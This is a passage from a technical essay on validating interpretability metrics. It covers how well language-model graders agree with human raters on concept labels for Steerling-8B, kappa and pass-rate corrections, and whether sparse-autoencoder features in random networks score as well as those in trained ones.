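The study supports the first premise for most of the lists it sampled, and the second for the 34 concepts whose names people compared. But the conclusion needs two more premises.

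One assumption is that results for lifted words also hold for promoted tokens. The people in the study saw only whole words in their dictionary forms, whereas the promoted tokens that the grader sees can include fragments, capitalised duplicates and unrelated words. For a concept about tropical storms, the lifted words might be "cyclone" and "landfall", while the promoted tokens might be "cycl", "Hur" and "STORM". Madsen and colleagues reasonably treat both lists as examples of one general problem, recovering a concept's name from words statistically associated with it, but nobody in the study rated a list of promoted tokens.

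The other missing premise is that the grader's ratings agree with people's. People's endorsement of the labels doesn't show this, because the grader could still apply them badly. Madsen and colleagues could test the premise by having the grader rate the same pairs of a name and a word list that people have already rated. There are roughly 170 pairs, with about five candidate names for each of 34 concepts. If the grader rated the distractors nearly as high as the real labels, the conclusion would fail even though both stated premises are true.

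The chain also covers only alignment. Guide Labs used a grader for crispness, usefulness and controversiality too, but its post on discovered concepts reports no human ratings for these three.

### How closely graders agree with people

Madsen and colleagues compared a grader with people on a related task, rating from 1 to 5 how relevant a tag or concept is to a passage of text. The grader rated 21.3 million tag-passage pairs, averaging 3.62, and people rated the tags for 50 of the passages. The people's ratings were about 0.4 points higher, so Madsen and colleagues consider the grader's scores conservative, if anything.

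This is a fair conclusion about the average, but it doesn't show that the grader and the people prefer the same tags. A grader that gave every tag a 3.6 would also be 0.4 points below people whose average was 4.0. Madsen and colleagues say the two sets of ratings track each other, but give no correlation or kappa.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck, has a weighted version for ratings on a scale. It treats large disagreements as worse than small ones:

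$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that one rater grades *i* and the other grades *j*, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two graded independently. With only two grades, $\kappa_w$ equals ordinary kappa. Suppose two raters each use the grades 0, 1 and 2 equally often. If they graded independently, their grades would differ by 8/9 of a point on average. If they instead differ by one point on 40 percent of items and agree on the rest, $\kappa_w$ is 0.55, but it falls to 0.10 if they differ by two points on those items.

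Kappa also depends on how often the raters pass an item. Two raters who each pass half the items and agree on 90 percent have a kappa of 0.8. If they each pass 90 percent of the items, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, so the same 90 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. In Atlas, 97.5 percent of the tag ratings reach the threshold for success, so even very high raw agreement about which tags pass would be weak evidence that the grader can detect bad tags.

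In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to explain small networks whose workings are known because each network implements a short program. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the explanations, and so did two people who didn't know which agent had written them. The researchers compared the lower of the two models' scores with the lower of the two people's scores, and reported kappa for several criteria.

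| What they rated | Items | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between graders and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the whole network's task | 62 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Description of one component's role | 110 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Whether a planned experiment would test a hypothesis | 110 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The graders' agreement with people was high for descriptions and much lower for experiments. But on experiments, the graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so the low figure may reflect a difficult criterion more than bad graders. Khan and colleagues left that criterion out of their official scores. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) warn, citing earlier research, that an automatic grader's agreement with people can look better than it is when the people are unsure.

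The graders in this study also had the advantage of comparing each description with a known correct answer, which most concepts lack. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel. It studied language models that also read images, and for each small patch of an image it found the five words whose representations inside the model were most similar to the patch's. GPT-5 saw the image with the patch marked and decided whether any of the five words matched it. On 1,020 cases, its verdicts agreed with the authors' own with a kappa of 0.68. This is good evidence that a grader can match words to a subject, but the test is easier than rating alignment, because one matching word out of five was enough to pass, whereas a top alignment rating requires most of the tokens to fit.

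Disagreement among people limits how well any grader can agree with them. If $R_p$ is the reliability of the people's ratings and $R_g$ that of the grader's, the correlation we observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_p R_g}$$

In the Atlas study, one person's rating of a word list's coherence had a reliability of 0.43. Even a perfect grader would therefore have a correlation of only 0.66 with one person's ratings, and 0.83 with the average of three people's. A correlation of 0.6 would be excellent against one person's ratings but mediocre against the average of three, so a study should report how much its human raters agree with each other as well as how much the grader agrees with them.

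### Labels that fit too easily

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can give a fluent name to an accidental pattern. If tags fall in the same cluster because they share a word but not a meaning, a model might still give the cluster a convincing name, and a grader that sees the same tags might call the name coherent. They conclude that a language model can't determine whether labels describe real concepts.

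The human study is reassuring about the labels. People rated them above the distractors, and ratings were higher for more coherent word lists, with a correlation of 0.46 for Atlas labels and 0.42 for names written by people. But only people rated the distractors, so the study doesn't show whether the grader would reject them.

Under the grader's instructions, proper nouns, abbreviations, fragments and related terms all count as relevant. For a concept about academic publishers, for example, "Penguin", "ISBN" and "imprint" all qualify. This is sensible because promoted tokens are often names or fragments, but it also makes it easier for a wrong label to get a high rating. The concept labeled "Month Names" promotes "Nikon" and "Modified" as well as the months. If its label were "Photo Metadata", a grader could reasonably count all 18 tokens as relevant and rate that label above the actual one.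 A high rating is therefore weak evidence for a label when a quite different one could also score 4 or 5.

A grader has to see the label to rate alignment, but the label may also influence how it reads the tokens. Krojer and colleagues found that GPT-5's verdicts became inconsistent when it saw the words with the sentences they came from, although people had no such trouble, so the final test showed GPT-5 only the words. In the alignment test, the instructions describe the label as "human-assigned", even though a language model wrote nearly all of the labels. This might make the grader more likely to accept them. Madsen and colleagues could check by removing the phrase and grading a sample again. For crispness, the simplest solution is to hide the label.

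Some labels may also get high ratings almost regardless of the tokens. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found something similar in graders of medical answers. Their classifier, shown only the criterion and not the answer, predicted better than chance whether a grader would pass the answer, and some of its scores exceeded 0.8. This doesn't prove that the grader is biased, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. Similarly, a classifier might predict alignment ratings from labels alone because "Month Names" has obvious tokens and "matter-of-fact" doesn't. Giving the grader each label with another concept's tokens would separate the two explanations, since any label that still scored well would be too easy to satisfy.

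### One model in several roles

In Atlas, a Mistral model wrote the tags, filtered the clusters and named those that remained. The same model also graded whether tags and concepts applied to passages, and later whether Steerling-8B's promoted tokens matched the labels. Its grades might be biased towards its own writing or repeat its earlier mistakes.

Khan and colleagues looked for favouritism by comparing their two graders' scores for each agent. The GPT-5.4 grader gave the GPT-5.4 agent's task descriptions an average of 0.73, while the Gemini grader gave them 0.67. For the Gemini agent's task descriptions, the Gemini grader gave 0.90 and the GPT-5.4 grader 0.85. These differences are consistent with favouritism, but they didn't change the ranking of the agents. On component descriptions, the GPT-5.4 grader gave the GPT-5.4 agent a lower score than the Gemini grader did (0.48 compared with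 0.58). Favouritism therefore seems to be a small problem, at least when the grader has a correct answer to compare with.

A bigger concern is that Mistral might repeat its tagging mistakes when it judges the concepts. Suppose it used the tag "mechanics" for both car repair and the rules of video games, and both kinds of passage ended up under one concept. Steerling-8B would learn a direction from both, and might promote "gearbox" and "respawn". Mistral might then accept the combination because it made the same connection when tagging.

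The process is only partly circular, because Steerling-8B, not Mistral, determines which tokens a concept promotes. If training had failed, the tokens would be unrelated to the labels, and a competent grader would detect the mismatch. People also endorsed a sample of the labels. A second grader from another model family would still be useful, because it would be less likely to make the same errors as Mistral.

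### Narrow scales and overlapping criteria

A language model can apply a criterion correctly and still use so little of the scale that its ratings are uninformative. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. In a sample of 60 that people also rated, Claude gave 59 the highest possible score for coherence. Its explanations suggest that it called a sentence coherent whenever it found no contradiction or faulty reasoning. Scoring this way could identify incoherent sentences but couldn't rank the coherent ones.

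Crispness, which clusters around 7 to 8 for both known and discovered concepts, may have the same problem. The Atlas relevance ratings are also very uniform, with a mean of 3.51 and a standard deviation of 0.41 across concepts. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign of consistent quality. Each concept has about 360 ratings, so random variation has mostly averaged out and the uniformity is unlikely to be due to chance. But it could come from the grader as easily as from the concepts.

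A narrow scale could also distort the forecast for larger models. In one of the two fits that Madsen and colleagues made for models like Steerling-8B, alignment levels off at 3.92, with a 90 percent interval from about 3.8 to 5. This plateau might mean that concepts stop improving, or only that the grader seldom gives a 5. Grading some handmade lists that fit their labels perfectly would help to show which. If those lists also averaged about 4, the grader would probably be the cause of the plateau.

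Graders can also mix up criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which language models followed their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and confused distinct criteria such as fluency and relevance. Han and colleagues found a low correlation that is better evidence of a narrow range of scores than of confused criteria. When they ranked five models by average score, the grader's coherence scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with people's coherence ratings, while its faithfulness and correctness scores each had a correlation of 0.90 with those same ratings. The grader gave four of the five models average coherence scores between 4.99 and 5, so the order of those four was nearly arbitrary.

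There is also some evidence that graders partly distinguish between criteria internally. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to study Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 while they graded news summaries. For each criterion, the researchers looked for features that fired more often on summaries that experts had rated well, or more often on ones they had rated badly. The sets of features for different criteria overlapped less than sets for the same criterion from different halves of the data.

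Haldar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the expert ratings from those features. The classifiers usually agreed with the experts more closely than the graders' own scores did. The largest gain was for fluency, where Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen. Some of this gain may come from learning how the experts used the scale, since the classifiers had 1,280 expert ratings to learn from and the graders had none.

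The negative values for fluency may be partly due to the rubric, which included an instruction to look for formatting problems, because every summary was in lower case. A rubric for token lists could cause a similar problem if it penalised noise. The grader might then mark down "hasn" and "weren", which a concept for negation should promote. The alignment prompt avoids this with an instruction that fragments count as relevant, but a crispness rubric without that instruction could produce lower scores for the same lists.

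Studies often word the same criterion differently. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that tested graders on fluency using the same set of summaries. One gave the grader no definition of fluency, and another wrote its own. The third used the original definition but confused poor fluency with "disfluency", a speech problem.

The opposite problem is a grader that hardly responds to the rubric. Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of a criterion and kept the answer the same, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's. When they kept the criterion and compared an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed in 37.7 percent of cases. The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed texts, so some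 reversals may have been faulty. Current graders probably do better. An easy check is to ask the grader how badly the tokens match the label and see whether the ratings reverse.

Guide Labs could also check whether its crispness and usefulness ratings measure different things. It published each rating as a separate histogram, so readers can't tell whether the same concepts score high on both. The concept "Open Parenthesis Variants" should be crisp but of little use to most people, while a loose mixture of words about medical advice might be useful to control but not crisp. If the grader gave such concepts similar scores on both criteria, the two ratings would mostly be measuring the same thing.

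### A protocol for testing a grader

The following tests would address most of these problems for the alignment metric, and they need only a few thousand calls to a grader:

1. **Human sample.** Draw 200 known and 200 discovered concepts at random, and ask three people to rate each one. They should see the same tokens, label and rubric as the grader. This would take 1,200 ratings, slightly more than the 1,025 in the second phase of the Atlas study.
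2. **Distractor labels.** Have the grader rate each list with its own label, the label of a similar concept and a random label. People rated the distractors in Atlas more than a point below the real labels, and a good grader should show a similar gap.
3. **Shuffled token lists.** Use the shuffled lists suggested earlier for crispness, each with a label that a language model has written for it. A distractor label was written for other tokens, so it may be easy to reject. A label written for a shuffled list tests whether the grader accepts a fluent name for an accidental pattern.
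4. **Repeat runs.** Madsen and colleagues run their grader at temperature 0, which makes it choose its most probable answer, so repeating an identical prompt tests very little. Change the order of the tokens and the wording of the rubric instead, and report how much the ratings vary.
5. **Second model family.** Repeat the grading with an unrelated model. Report each model's agreement with the people as well as the two models' agreement with each other, since both models could share a mistake.

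The concepts that people rate should be chosen at random, because choosing them by the grader's ratings would distort its measured error rates. For example, a sample of only highly rated concepts would contain none of the good concepts that the grader had wrongly rejected. The human raters also need a clear definition and examples, because agreement with unsound human ratings doesn't make a grader valid. Chehbouni and colleagues describe decades of research in which human raters received vague criteria.

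### Correcting a pass rate

With the human sample, one can estimate how many concepts are good even if the grader makes many mistakes. Suppose a concept passes if the grader rates it 4 or 5, and count it as good if people's average rating is at least 4. Let *s* be the share of good concepts that the grader passes, *f* the share of bad concepts that it passes, and *g* the unknown share of concepts that are good. The overall pass rate is then

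$$p = s\,g + f\,(1 - g), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

If the grader passes 90 percent of good concepts and 30 percent of bad ones, a pass rate of 60 percent means that (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 50 percent, are good. In a group of 1,000 concepts, 450 of the 500 good ones and 150 of the 500 bad ones would pass. This calculation gives the correct number of good concepts but doesn't identify which grades are wrong, so a quarter of the 600 concepts that passed would still be bad.

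The estimate is only as precise as the error rates. If they were measured on 100 good and 100 bad concepts, the 95 percent interval for *g* would run from about 41 to 59 percent, even if the pass rate were known exactly. Error rates from shuffled lists would be a poor substitute, because a real bad concept such as Negation Meets Commerce is less obviously bad than 18 random tokens, and the grader would probably pass it more often.

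Kappa is closely related to this correction. If half the items in the human sample are good, kappa equals *s* − *f*, the factor by which the grader shrinks any difference between two groups in their share of good concepts. In the example, kappa is 0.6, so a true difference of 10 points would become a 6-point difference in pass rates.

The same reasoning applies to Krojer and colleagues' main result. GPT-5 judged 68 percent of image patches interpretable with their method and 32 percent with an older one. If about half of their 1,020 cases were true matches, the kappa of 0.68 implies that the true difference was about 53 points instead of 36. Kappa doesn't determine the true percentage for either method, though. If GPT-5 accepted 85 percent of true matches and 17 percent of the rest, the corrected figure for the new method would be 75 percent. If it accepted 90 percent of true matches and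 22 percent of the rest, which gives the same kappa, the corrected figure would be 68 percent.

By keeping the lower score, Khan and colleagues in effect required both graders to pass a concept, which can reduce the errors themselves. If two graders each have the error rates above and make mistakes independently, both would pass 81 percent of good concepts but 9 percent of bad ones. With equal numbers of good and bad concepts, 90 percent of passing concepts would be good, up from 75 percent with one grader. If the graders always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. Two models trained on similar text would probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

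The correction can mislead when the grader's error rates differ between two groups. A language model wrote the labels of Steerling-8B's discovered concepts from their promoted tokens, so a grader may be more likely to pass a bad discovered concept than a bad known one. Suppose the grader passes 90 percent of the good concepts in both groups, but 30 percent of bad known concepts and 45 percent of bad discovered ones. If 60 percent of each group passed, half of the known concepts would be good but only a third of the discovered ones. Comparing the two groups therefore requires human ratings from both.

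## Whether a highly scored concept was learned and is used by the model

A grader that agreed perfectly with people could still establish only that a concept is clear and that its label fits, not that the model learned the concept or uses it. For example, a feature that fires on every occurrence of the word "colour" is easy to recognise, but an untrained network could contain one too, because the word is already in the input text.

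To test whether a concept was learned, researchers create a random baseline by removing some of the learning, then calculate the score again, as Tigges and colleagues did with random directions. If the score measures what the network has learned, it should fall. If it hardly changes, a high score may still show that the features are easy to describe, but it isn't evidence that training produced them.

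### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the learning from the language model itself. They used the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | as trained | as trained |
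| Randomised, embeddings kept | random, with each matrix's original mean and variance | as trained |
| Randomised throughout | random, with each matrix's original mean and variance | random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | starting values, before any training | starting values |
| Noise control | as trained | new random noise each time a token appears |

They trained a separate SAE on each version at each layer they studied, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the features and then, in the fuzzing test, judged whether marked tokens fitted a label. The score was the probability that it would rank a random correct example above a random incorrect one (the area under the ROC curve), so 0.5 is chance.

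In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The control's weights are fully trained, but a word such as "colour" gets a different vector each time it appears, so the network cannot recognise it. A network with random weights gives each token a consistent vector, which is apparently enough for a high fuzzing score.

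Randomised versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in a single-layer network in 2023. Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because larger models get larger SAEs, whose features are more specific and so easier to describe. However, they also found that on Pythia-1B, an SAE with a thirty-second of the usual number of features had similar fuzzing scores, which counts against this explanation.

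The score does depend on how well the SAE has learned. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-1B on only a million tokens, the scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones. A high score is therefore some evidence that the SAE has found a regularity in the activations, but not that the regularity came from the language model's training.

### Features tied to a single token

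The features of random networks look different from those of trained networks when one reads the text that activates them. In the following examples, the texts that activate a feature share a token and little else. One feature in a randomised Pythia-6.9B fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company name Stark Raving Solutions. Another fires on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and the name Hans Christian Andersen. At step 0, before any training, a feature for "trainers" covers both sports shoes and people who train others.

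Heap and colleagues measure this with token entropy. They take a feature's top examples, calculate each distinct token's share of the total activation, and compute the entropy of those shares with the formula used earlier for concentration. A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on eight British spellings has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08.

In the trained models, token entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have lower fuzzing scores. Only the trained version had features that fired on many different tokens and also had labels that predicted well when they fired.

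This is a problem for any metric that rewards concentration. Such a metric would score the "Stark" feature higher than the one for British spellings, although an untrained network can produce the first and probably not the second. The finding doesn't apply directly to Guide Labs' concentration, which describes the tokens that a concept promotes, whereas token entropy describes the tokens on which a feature fires. But a concept that promotes a single token would also get the highest possible concentration, even if the model had to learn very little to represent it.

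High entropy combined with a high fuzzing score is a useful sign of a feature's quality, because the feature's label must then cover many different tokens. Low entropy alone doesn't prove that a feature is trivial, since even the trained Pythia-6.9B has a first-layer feature that fires almost entirely on "Security". The noise control had consistently high entropy because its features fired on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone isn't a good measure of quality either.

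### Structure that was already in the text

One reply to these results is that the features of a random network may be perfectly real. Language is sparse, in the sense that any passage involves only a few of the many things one could write about. Suppose that a vector *x* is a sum of a few directions, one for each thing present:

$$x = Dz, \qquad Wx = (WD)z$$

Here *z* is a long list that is nearly all zeros, and each column of *D* is the direction for one item. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* changes the directions but not which items are active, so an SAE can still find the items. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found that the sparse structure was still visible after passing through a small random network with such a step.

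Random networks might also add sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured noise through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the output with fewer active features than it needed for the noise itself. They did not determine which effect matters more in large language models.

If the reply is right, the "Stark" feature is meaningful but the language model did not learn it. The feature might help someone search a collection of documents, but an auditor could not use it to find out what the model learned in training. The reply also explains why the baseline may be less of a problem for other kinds of data. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be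 rare in the way a word is.

Models with equal average scores can also have different features. For example, a trained model and a random one could both average 0.85, even if the first had features for both words and abstract topics and the second had features only for words. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score cannot show that SAEs find learned features in trained models, not that SAEs fail to find them.

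### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the opposite experiment. They kept the language model trained and limited what the SAE could learn, in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction is random and stays fixed, but the SAE learns when the feature fires.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when a feature fires are random and stay fixed, apart from a learned threshold, but the SAE learns the feature's direction.
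- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The first of three tests, for interpretability, was a form of detection with 200 features per SAE and 100 passages per feature. The second, sparse probing, found the one feature that best distinguished texts with some property, such as being a positive review, and trained a classifier on that feature alone. The third, causal editing, replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

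In the main comparison, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These scores are averages over three training runs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and no single baseline achieved all three of the partly random SAEs' scores.

| SAE | Probing | Editing | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
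| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Which part of the SAE is frozen also matters. The interpretability score depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn sensible firing patterns. An SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the fairer baseline, and only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7. So the score does fall when the encoder is not trained.

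A soft-frozen feature can still turn a long way towards a real concept. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so their argument still holds, in a weaker form.

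Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The advantage is usually real, but it is small given how much less the baselines learn. On the second Gemma layer and on Llama, all the editing scores were between 0.48 and 0.53, so the test hardly distinguished one SAE from another. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs.

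### Building the baseline into the score

Part of the problem with probing is the number of features. An SAE with 73,728 of them offers so many candidates that some will match a property by chance. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, correct for this in SAEs for image models. They match features to attributes that people have annotated, such as a bird's striped belly, and score each match with F1. They then subtract the average that an untrained SAE gets by the same procedure:

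$$\Delta\text{Match} = \text{Match}_{\text{trained}} - \text{Match}_{\text{untrained}}$$

Suppose a trained SAE scores 0.60 and an untrained SAE of the same size scores 0.35, while at a larger size the trained SAE scores 0.66 and the untrained one 0.45. The larger trained SAE has the better raw score but improves less over its untrained baseline, by 0.21 compared with 0.25.

A match can still be accidental. For example, a feature that detects branches may match striped bellies because birds with striped bellies usually sit on branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. A feature for striped bellies should switch on when only the belly changes, from solid to striped. Of the metrics they compared, only their matching score and this perturbation test reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger SAEs tended to match the annotations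 better but respond less well to the edited images, so a better match does not always mean a better feature. In text, one could change "colour" to "color" in a sentence and check whether the feature for British spellings switches off.

A metric can also be checked by tracking its score during training. Chanin (2026) did this for six SAEBench metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Two of them test whether deleting features from an SAE affects only the intended concept. With 500 features deleted, both scores got worse as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

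SAEBench's interpretability score did not have this fault, and it was reliable. Five runs of it on one SAE averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But when Chanin compared four close variants of one SAE design, differences between training runs and checkpoints hid any difference between the variants. A developer who tested each variant once could easily choose one that scored highest by chance.

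### Interpretability scores and steering

A concept that the model has learned may still have little effect on its output. Steering tests this, because if the concept does affect the output, the text should change as the label predicts. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's average SAEBench interpretability score with its average steering score. The steering score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, which a language model gives for the presence of the concept, how well the text follows the instruction, and fluency.

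The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and usefulness for steering was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative in the two least sparse groups, though each group had only 15 SAEs.

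A weak relation is what we would expect, since the interpretability score tests a feature's input side and steering depends on its output side.

Many features also barely steer at all. Average steering scores were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so Wang and colleagues looked for a way to select better features. They amplified each feature and measured the change in

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \ln p_j$$

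where the $p_j$ are the probabilities of the *k* likeliest next tokens. They kept the features that changed this number most, in either direction. Average steering scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40. Some of this gain may come from hindsight, since Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

After selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relation disappears among the most effective features. However, this correlation uses the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score, rather than the score itself. Suppose selection raises a less interpretable SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one's from 0.20 to 0.50. The more interpretable SAE still steers better, but its gain is 150 percent and the other's is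 200 percent. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict the percentage gain from selection, but it leaves open whether interpretability predicts how well the selected features steer.

### How much of Steerling's output comes from concepts

An SAE describes a model from outside, but Steerling-8B computes its output partly from its concepts, so one can measure their share directly. If the known part, the discovered part and the residual add $s_k$, $s_d$ and $s_r$ to a token's score, Madsen and colleagues define concept contribution as

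$$\text{contribution} = \frac{|s_k| + |s_d|}{|s_k| + |s_d| + |s_r|}$$

and average it over predictions on text that the model did not see in training. In Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, the company put this share at over 84 percent. Madsen and colleagues give 0.851 at the end of the main training run and 0.876 after a further 150 billion tokens.

Very different predictions can have the same contribution, as three invented cases show:

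| Known | Discovered | Residual | Token's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 0.84 |
| 8 | −8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.91 |

The first prediction comes almost entirely from concepts with trained-in labels, and the second from discovered concepts that software labelled afterwards. In the third, the two concept parts cancel out and the residual supplies the whole score. Its contribution is still the highest of the three because the formula ignores signs. The formula also counts additions that don't affect the prediction. For example, if the concepts add 8 to the score of every token in the vocabulary, the contribution is high but the probabilities don't change.

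Guide Labs has better evidence that the concepts matter. When it removed the residual from the finished model, performance on several standard benchmarks fell only slightly, which would be unlikely if the residual determined most predictions. However, in a smaller trial, Madsen and colleagues trained a model without a residual. This raised the contribution to 1 by definition, but the model was worse, so they kept the residual.

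Neither result depends on the labels. Swapping the names "Month Names" and "Open Parenthesis Variants" would change neither the contribution nor the effect of removing the residual. The discovered concepts could make a large total contribution even if each one were a mixture like "Negation Meets Commerce", because training evaluates only their sum.

Steering tests the labels more directly. At the end of the main training run, Madsen and colleagues steered the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly each text expressed the concept's label. The average rating was 1.07, compared with 0.03 for unsteered text, so many of the labels describe what their directions promote. But about a third of the less frequent concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers steered towards them, even though the model's concept contribution was already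 about 0.85.

Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such interventions in the model's training. They then trained it to activate a concept when they injected its direction and to favour words associated with that concept, and the average rating rose to 1.25. This training makes the model easier to control, but the higher rating is weaker evidence about how the model uses its concepts without steering.

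To test whether a model learned and uses a highly scored concept, one could take ordinary text on which the concept is active and remove only that concept's contribution. If the label is right and the model uses the concept, the words that the label describes should become less likely, and the drop should be larger than when another active concept of similar size is removed instead.
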